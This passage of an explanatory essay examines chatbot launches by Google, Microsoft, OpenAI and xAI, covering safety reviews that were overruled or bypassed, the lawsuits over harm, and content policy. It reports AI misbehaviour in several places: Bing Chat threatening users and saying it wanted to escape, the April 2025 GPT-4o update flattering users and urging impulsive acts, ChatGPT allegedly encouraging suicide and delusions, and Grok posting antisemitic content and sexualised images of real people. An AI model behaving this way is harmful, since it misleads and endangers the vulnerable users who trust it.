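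Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February. Google's advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Google's parent company lost about $100bn in market value in a day after the press noticed the error. Dean had been right about the reputational risk, but Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain six weeks later, as an "experiment" with a waiting list.

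In April 2023, the New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for such reviews, had altered their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg, which published its own investigation that month, that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited release. Bloomberg also quoted one employee who called Bard "a pathological liar" and reported that Bard had given another employee scuba-diving advice that could have led to serious injury or death.

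Gennai and the reviewers disagree about what she did to the document. Even by her account, the executives who approved the release worked for a company that had just declared an emergency. Google's earlier caution had protected the public only because it also served the company's interests.

### What Microsoft had seen before Bing Chat

Microsoft's Bing, by contrast, had much to gain from a chatbot and little reputation to protect. Kahn puts Bing's share of the search market at about 3% and Google's at more than 90%, and says Google's share brought in $120bn in the first nine months of 2022. If revenue followed share, each percentage point was worth about $1.3bn in that period.

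Microsoft opened Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited set of users on 7 February 2023. Users soon reported that it insulted and threatened them. The New York Times published a conversation in which it told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. According to Fortune (2023), it also claimed that he was not happily married.

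Microsoft found that the trouble mostly came in long conversations. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and by June it had raised them to 30 and 300. The first limit made the chatbot much less useful for anything complicated, but Microsoft said most users found their answers within five turns.

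Microsoft could have known about the problem sooner. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that similar problems had appeared when Microsoft tested the chatbot publicly in November 2022. One user had complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and had called reporting it useless. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

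Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the launch by saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that "you have to get it out and test it with people". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of companies using customers as testers. Mehdi's general point is sound, but it doesn't help Microsoft much here, because the company had already released the chatbot to people in India for testing, and they had found the fault three months before the launch.

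### Whether the Indian test bypassed the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to prevent this kind of mistake. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, and that the board would review any model with certain capabilities before its first release. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

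Several accounts say the Indian test went ahead without that review, and there is little reason to doubt this, since Microsoft has admitted it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had proceeded without clearance. Microsoft told the New York Times in 2024 that the test used no OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying it had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

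OpenAI's directors again learned of it by accident. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of an employee who pulled McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. According to a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman also told the board in the winter of 2022 that the safety committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

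The 2026 trial produced a similar allegation about a different model. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Murati testified that she believed this was untrue. Musk's lawyers said a model had skipped review, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after the Indian test, but some reports of the trial confuse the two.

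### Could the companies control their chatbots?

Alexander had raised a more basic problem two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in a post called *Perhaps It Is a Bad Thing That the World's Leading AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs*. OpenAI, with its reputation at stake, had trained its chatbot hard not to make offensive remarks or explain how to commit crimes, but users got round the training almost at once. Alexander argued that people had long expected companies to work out how to control AI once they needed to, and that OpenAI now needed to but couldn't. He didn't think that ChatGPT was dangerous.

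He expected more training to make such failures rarer. That would be good enough for a chatbot, since an occasional rude answer does little harm, but not for a system so powerful that a single failure could be a disaster. Two OpenAI researchers conceded something similar in July 2023. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes them as writing that their current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

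Several writers who worried about AI did not think Bing Chat was the further proof it appeared to be. 80,000 Hours compared it to a video game shipped full of bugs. It could be cruel, but it couldn't tell people much that they couldn't find on the internet, and its threats probably came from poor training rather than any goal of its own. Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, also thought the fault might be easy to fix. But he was disturbed that nobody could explain it, and he warned that a quick fix "might even provide false reassurance".

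Both sides can cite Microsoft's fix. The company stopped users from having long conversations rather than making the model behave well in them, which suggests that it couldn't quickly correct the model itself. Yet the limit worked within days. A company can constrain a system that it doesn't understand, provided that it knows when the system misbehaves and can keep it out of those situations. Microsoft knew when Bing misbehaved because the faults were conspicuous and users posted them online. A chatbot that gave subtly bad advice would have been much harder to constrain this way.

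80,000 Hours also argued that companies will take more care as their systems become more dangerous, so carelessness with Bing is weak evidence of how they would treat something lethal. This is plausible if the company knows what it has built. But Labenz thought that even the OpenAI staff who interviewed him in 2022 didn't grasp how powerful GPT-4 was, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its argument would be less comforting if a company could create a dangerous system without realising it.

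### Were these calculated risks?

The first section set out four things a company should be able to show before it calls a release a calculated risk.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Bard) | Microsoft (Bing Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the hazards | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated their probability and size | No published estimate | No published estimate | No published estimate |
| Compared the alternatives | Yes, at least for the choice of model | Partly | Little sign of it |
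| Someone answerable, with power to reverse | Could reverse; board not told | Could reverse; reviewers reportedly overruled | Could reverse; safety board bypassed in early tests |

OpenAI missed the hazards of scale. If Altman's guess about the hype was also his guess about the number of users, any estimate of a harm that grows with use, such as bad medical advice, would have been about ten times too low. OpenAI did better on alternatives, because it had a stronger model ready and released the weaker one. This is the clearest example of restraint in the three cases, though OpenAI gave up little by it, since the weaker model was enough to make it famous.

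Google considered alternatives to a general release, trying narrow demonstrations first and then a waiting list. But nothing it learned about Bard's accuracy between December and March explains why it changed its decision. Microsoft also used a waiting list, and it deserves some credit for fixing its chatbot quickly. It still has the weakest case of the three companies for its release, because its own testers and its main supplier had both told it what would go wrong.

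All three companies kept their models' weights private, so they could still restrict their chatbots or switch them off. None of them needed anyone else's permission to launch. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check.

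## GPT-4o: a chatbot that flattered its users, and the lawsuits over harm

Bing Chat's faults were easy to spot because it insulted people and they complained. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT had used since May 2024. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that users were more likely to enjoy. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Courts are still deciding whether the company must pay for harm that ChatGPT allegedly did at other times to its users and to people those users attacked.

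### How user ratings produced flattery

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

When OpenAI trains an update by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

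In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell a bad invention. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 7 on the main signal and 9 from users.

| Weight on user ratings | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 7.6 |

Once user ratings count for more than 20% of the score, the flattering answer scores higher. Training repeats such comparisons over many answers, so the model becomes more flattering wherever flattery scores better, even if nobody at the company wants that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting quirks in the people who rate it "rather than actually improving the responses".

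The timing of ratings makes the problem worse, because users usually rate an answer before they know whether the advice was any good. Someone who wants to send a furious email to his boss may rate the chatbot's encouragement highly and regret the email the next morning. OpenAI found that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

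### Why OpenAI launched the update

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But updates did not have to pass a sycophancy test before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic chatbot is most dangerous to users who trust it and mean no harm.

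The company relied on good numbers despite a few experts' unease, and a week later it described this decision as "the wrong call". In its post-mortem, it wrote only that "we decided to launch", without naming anyone.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by the same measure. A model that had learned to flatter was therefore likely to pass. The experts' unease was the only evidence that came neither from users' approval nor from tests designed to find other faults. OpenAI could have acted on it with little disruption by keeping the previous version running while it investigated.

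### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

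OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users whose chatbot suddenly praised all their ideas had little reason to suspect a fault in training.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates first, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This is the kind of lesson from use that OpenAI cites in favour of releasing early, but its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy.

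### A small share of 800 million people

Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users might be in serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | People, if there are 800 million users |
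|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so the total lies somewhere between 1.2 million and almost 3 million people a week.

A company can easily miss harm this rare in a trial. Among 10,000 people trying a new version, about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning in a week and about seven signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new version handled all of them badly, the average rating would hardly move. After a general release, though, a rare failure affects many people. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to just one in 100 of the 1.2 million users who showed signs of suicidal planning, 12,000 people would receive one every week.

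That 1% is invented. OpenAI did report that an updated GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, behaved as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations for the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental-health tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong. This also affects the comparison between versions, because a new model will tend to look much better than an old one on a test made from the old one's mistakes.

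OpenAI also estimated that replies it defined as undesired had fallen by 65% to 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations. Their judgement is more independent than OpenAI's, although OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The counts of distressed people could be too high or too low, because OpenAI's detection system misses some and wrongly flags others. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test would find 99 of the 100 who are ill and also flag 9,999 who are healthy.

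Even perfect counts could not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people were suicidal or psychotic before chatbots existed, and some of them now talk to one. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them worse, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT helped. But they matter in court because they show that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that vulnerable people were using its product in very large numbers.

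### Negligence and product liability

A court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death or injury, and it may have a complete record of what the chatbot wrote to that person. It does not need to know the chatbot's average effect on 800 million people. The plaintiffs mainly rely on two long-established ways of making a company pay for harm.

To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the harm. Under the Learned Hand rule, for instance, it would be hard to justify skipping a precaution as easy as keeping the old version of GPT-4o for another week. Some families also rely on negligence per se, which treats breaking a statute as proof of carelessness. In four cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the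 statute is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, explains that under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

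| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the court must decide | Whether the company took reasonable care | Whether the product was defective |
| Most useful evidence | What staff knew, and what precautions would have cost | What the chatbot did, and what customers could expect of it |
| OpenAI's reply in the shooting cases | It had no duty to warn anyone | ChatGPT is not a product |

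With either route, a company would expect to pay for a larger share of the harm, which in the earlier worked model makes it wait longer before a release. That share can remain small even if the law favours the victims. If one in ten injured families sues, and half of those win full compensation, the company pays for 5% of the harm.

### The Character.AI case

The first big test of these theories involved Character.AI, which two of LaMDA's engineers left Google to found. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)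 reports.

The judge also kept Google and the two founders in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented the family. The family alleged that Google gave the start-up significant help and knew about the dangers. If other courts follow her ruling, a large company can't escape liability simply by leaving a risky chatbot to a smaller partner. But they may not follow it, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case.

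### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents filed the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach".

He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it played no part in his death. If his parents are right, the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered acceptable were dangerous, including the kind it restored when it withdrew the update.

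In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. But the company had already written in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Long conversations had also been Bing Chat's weak point. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced it would send conversations showing acute distress to a more careful model and strengthen protections for teenagers.

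Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). One complaint, as Tech Justice Law summarises it, alleges that OpenAI's business strategy is to release powerful products to the public and learn from what happens, and OpenAI calls much the same strategy iterative deployment.

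In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of the cases, including Raine, before one judge in San Francisco. According to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, there were about two dozen cases by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thought the litigation could take years.

Two of the suits concern the same murder-suicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions about her. His estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal suit thrown out as a duplicate, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either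 death. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide.

OpenAI can argue that Soelberg accepted some risk by choosing to use ChatGPT, but his mother, Adams, had agreed to nothing, so it can't make that argument about her.

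### Did OpenAI have to warn anyone?

Two mass shootings have raised the harder question of what a company must do when a user may be planning to hurt someone else. Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company also argued that nobody should hold a chatbot liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. In late November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the suits.

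OpenAI has a much weaker case for saying that it could not have known about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The company had closed her account the previous June because of violent content, but it did not tell the police because it judged that the conversations fell short of its own threshold of an imminent and credible risk. She then opened a second account. Altman published a letter in April regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities.

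Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents some of the victims, alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police. If that is true, OpenAI's monitoring had detected the danger when its leaders decided not to report it.

In these cases, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Since *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, California courts have required therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. The comparison is imperfect, because a therapist has a few dozen patients and can judge each of them in person. Still, OpenAI had already identified the shooter's account and closed it, so the plaintiffs are not claiming that it should have found a stranger among 800 million users.

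The first seven Tumbler Ridge suits came in April 2026. Surviving teachers, staff and students filed another 30 in September, and the province of British Columbia and a school district have also sued. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT become public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let OpenAI keep only weapon-making instructions and one name secret. Outsiders will then be able to judge how clear the warning signs were.

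### The states' lawsuits and the number pending

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states object, for example, to ratings that presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also say that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

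A claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than a claim about a death, because the state can focus on what OpenAI told parents and what it knew. Tests of the chatbot are useful evidence in a case about misleading statements. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then repeated the questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of the 1,200 answers as harmful. This suggests that a determined 13-year-old could get harmful answers, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary teenagers receive them, because the researchers were trying to elicit them.

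The reported counts add up to roughly 80 suits by early December 2026, including the nine from states. The true number may be higher or lower, since plaintiffs' lawyers expected many more and courts can merge or dismiss cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December, describes families who were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

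Courts have occasionally acted before a case ended. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

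### Objections to a duty of care

The families want courts to recognise that a chatbot company owes a duty of care to its users, and in some cases to the people its users threaten. Some legislators want to put similar liability into law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and so end the argument over whether ChatGPT is one.

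One objection is that adults should be free to choose the chatbot they like, even a flattering one. Most people who enjoy a little flattery come to no harm. After the April update, OpenAI argued that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people, and proposed letting users choose between several. This is a good reason to let informed adults set the tone of their own chatbot, but it does little to justify the April update, which OpenAI had not announced. The argument is weakest for children and for people who are losing touch with reality.

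Free speech is a harder issue. If a company is liable whenever a reader misuses true information, publishers of chemistry textbooks could be liable too. Plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by challenging the chatbot's design, such as its imitation of affection or its tendency to agree, rather than particular facts or opinions. But a chatbot's design affects users through words, so courts will struggle to regulate the design without also regulating speech. The ruling against Character.AI came early in a case that later settled, so other judges have plenty of room to disagree.

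A duty of care may also make chatbots too restrictive. A company can be sued for a harmful answer about suicide, but rarely for refusing a conversation that would have helped. The safest policy for the company may be to have the chatbot give a hotline number and say nothing more, which could be worse for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

A broad duty to report users would harm some of them. If OpenAI had called the police about every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning, it would have made more than a million reports a week, many of them about people who were in no danger or who needed a doctor instead. A narrower duty, which is easier to defend, could require a company to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm or reinforces delusions, and to have a person promptly review accounts it has already closed for threats of violence. Neither requirement would stop ChatGPT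 from discussing suicide with someone who needs to talk about it.

### The adult mode that OpenAI abandoned

In October 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI published its distress figures, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He described this as treating adults like adults. The company also expected it to bring in revenue. OpenAI abandoned the plan in March 2026, after staff and investors objected and its age checks made errors.

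The case for letting users decide is stronger for sexual conversations than it was for the sycophantic update, because an adult would have had to ask for them. But it depends on how well the age check works. If the check mistook one minor in ten for an adult, 100,000 of every million minors using ChatGPT could have had sexual conversations with it. OpenAI could have made the check stricter, but it would have had to turn away more adults or ask them for identity documents.

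OpenAI launched the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts, even though a delay would have done it little harm. With adult mode, it gave up expected revenue. The objections to adult mode were more specific than the testers' doubts, and some came from investors, who lose money if a scandal or lawsuit costs more than a feature earns. By March 2026, OpenAI was defending a dozen coordinated suits over harm to its users, including two about teenagers who had died. An investor worried about such losses could oppose adult mode without caring much about the teenagers, and might have accepted the same age-check errors in a more profitable product.

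## Grok: a chatbot sold on having fewer restrictions

By the time OpenAI dropped its adult mode in March 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had been selling something similar for months. xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, promising it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In August 2025 the company added a Spicy Mode for sexual images, according to TechSpot. Musk has also presented Grok as a political counterweight to ChatGPT, and The Decoder quotes him as wanting to train it on "politically incorrect facts".

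People can use Grok through its app and website, or by mentioning its account on X, Musk's social network, where its replies are public. xAI bought X in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### The case against heavy constraint

Refusals also do harm. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a painkiller, and a woman with a stalker may need to know how people hide trackers in cars. Suppose one in 10,000 questions on such subjects comes from someone planning a crime, and a filter stops 90% of those people but wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else. In a million questions, it would stop 90 would-be criminals and turn away almost 20,000 people who meant no harm. That is worth doing if the questions are about making a pathogen, but not if the criminals could find the answer in a library. Companies can easily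 underestimate this harm because a wrongly refused question is less likely to make the news than a crime their chatbot helped with.

The case for fewer restrictions is stronger for opinions. If the few companies behind the most popular chatbots all train their models to avoid the same views, they could narrow public debate more than any newspaper can. The companies may also be wrong. Facebook spent more than three months of 2021 removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, then allowed them again once the possibility of a laboratory leak was getting serious attention. An adult who can lawfully buy an obscene or extreme book may also reasonably ask why a company should stop him from getting the same material from a chatbot.

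xAI is a poor advertisement for this argument, because Grok's makers have steered its opinions too. In February 2025 an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. Grok 4, which came out that July, searched for Musk's own posts when users asked about subjects such as immigration and abortion, The Decoder reported. No model is neutral, as the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told PolitiFact, since developers align every one of them to some set of preferences. Users can at least judge the steering better if they can read the chatbot's instructions, and xAI deserves credit for publishing Grok's.

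### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt that weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. xAI removed the line and paused Grok's replies the same day.

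When xAI apologised on 12 July, it instead blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It said the update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk gave two other explanations, first that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model for him to fix with the system prompt.

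These explanations need different fixes. A company can delete an instruction in minutes, but retraining a model may take months. The timing fits both the line added that weekend and the code update, and only xAI can inspect the code. If Musk was right about the underlying model, deleting instructions only hid a fault that another instruction could expose again. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

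xAI already had good reason to be careful with instructions. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change, and promised to monitor Grok constantly and control changes to its prompt. Two months later, it still took the company 16 hours to stop the faulty version.

On 9 July, the day after the posts, xAI released Grok 4. The company didn't publish a system card, the usual report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, until 20 August, so for six weeks outsiders had no such account of which dangers it had tested for. Outsiders could spot the antisemitic posts without a system card, as they had Bing Chat's insults, but dangerous advice in private conversations would have been easier to miss.

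### Sexualised pictures of real people

In late December 2025, X began letting users alter photographs with Grok, including photographs of other people. Requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users had Grok undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

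The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that tested ChatGPT on self-harm, made its own estimate.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear |
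| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The centre's broader definition explains at least part of the gap. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of the images in a third sample of 20,000 showed people in minimal attire. The three samples leave little doubt that Grok made well over a million sexualised images.

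According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre did not examine the prompts or original photos, or establish who had consented. Its total is therefore not a count of victims, and may include invented people and users' pictures of themselves.

The centre found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more error. Even the low end of that range would be a terrible total for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the evidence by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the centre's definition of a sexualised image is not a legal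 one.

xAI had little basis for calling this a calculated risk. Vergnolle cites internal documents reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had also sent the EU three annual reports on the risks of its service. None of them assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### How xAI tightened the tool

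X first responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing such users is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the company, because Grok's own account had produced and published the pictures.

| Date | New restriction | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2026 | Only paying users can make images through X | Undress people by paying, or free on Grok's website |
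| 14 January | Grok's X account stops putting real people in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere | Make such images in Grok's app and website where they are legal |
| By October | Grok's app and website stop showing or making pornographic images for UK users | Make them from other countries, subject to local limits |

The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, and it makes abusers easier to trace. But Futurism points out that paying users could still undress people in images, so xAI charged for this ability for about five days.

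The later restrictions worked unevenly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, says xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January, but Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that the app and website still produced sexual content in private. In February, Reuters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform in June.

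### Opinions and injuries

The case for fewer restrictions does not cover sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of free opinion, accepts that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. An adult who asks Grok for a crude political joke, or for a sexual picture of someone who doesn't exist, mainly affects himself. If he asks for a sexual picture of his neighbour, he harms her.

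A company can restrict the pictures a chatbot makes without restricting the opinions it expresses. X stopped Grok's account from generating pictures of real people in bikinis about two weeks after the flood of them began, without needing to change what Grok could say about immigration. xAI could therefore have blocked the pictures from the start and still kept its promise of an outspoken chatbot.

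Some legitimate uses would have been lost. A ridiculous picture of a government minister can be political comment, and Musk evidently didn't mind being shown in a bikini. A company could still allow clothed caricatures, or let people alter photographs of themselves after proving who they are. Protecting everyone else seems more important than keeping the remaining jokes.

xAI could also argue that the marginal risk was low, since other "nudifying" tools already existed. Those tools had never had Grok's ease of use or distribution, as Imran Ahmed, the centre's chief executive, told the New York Times. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A pornographic video can be much worse than a bikini picture, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. In any case, each new picture adds to the harm.

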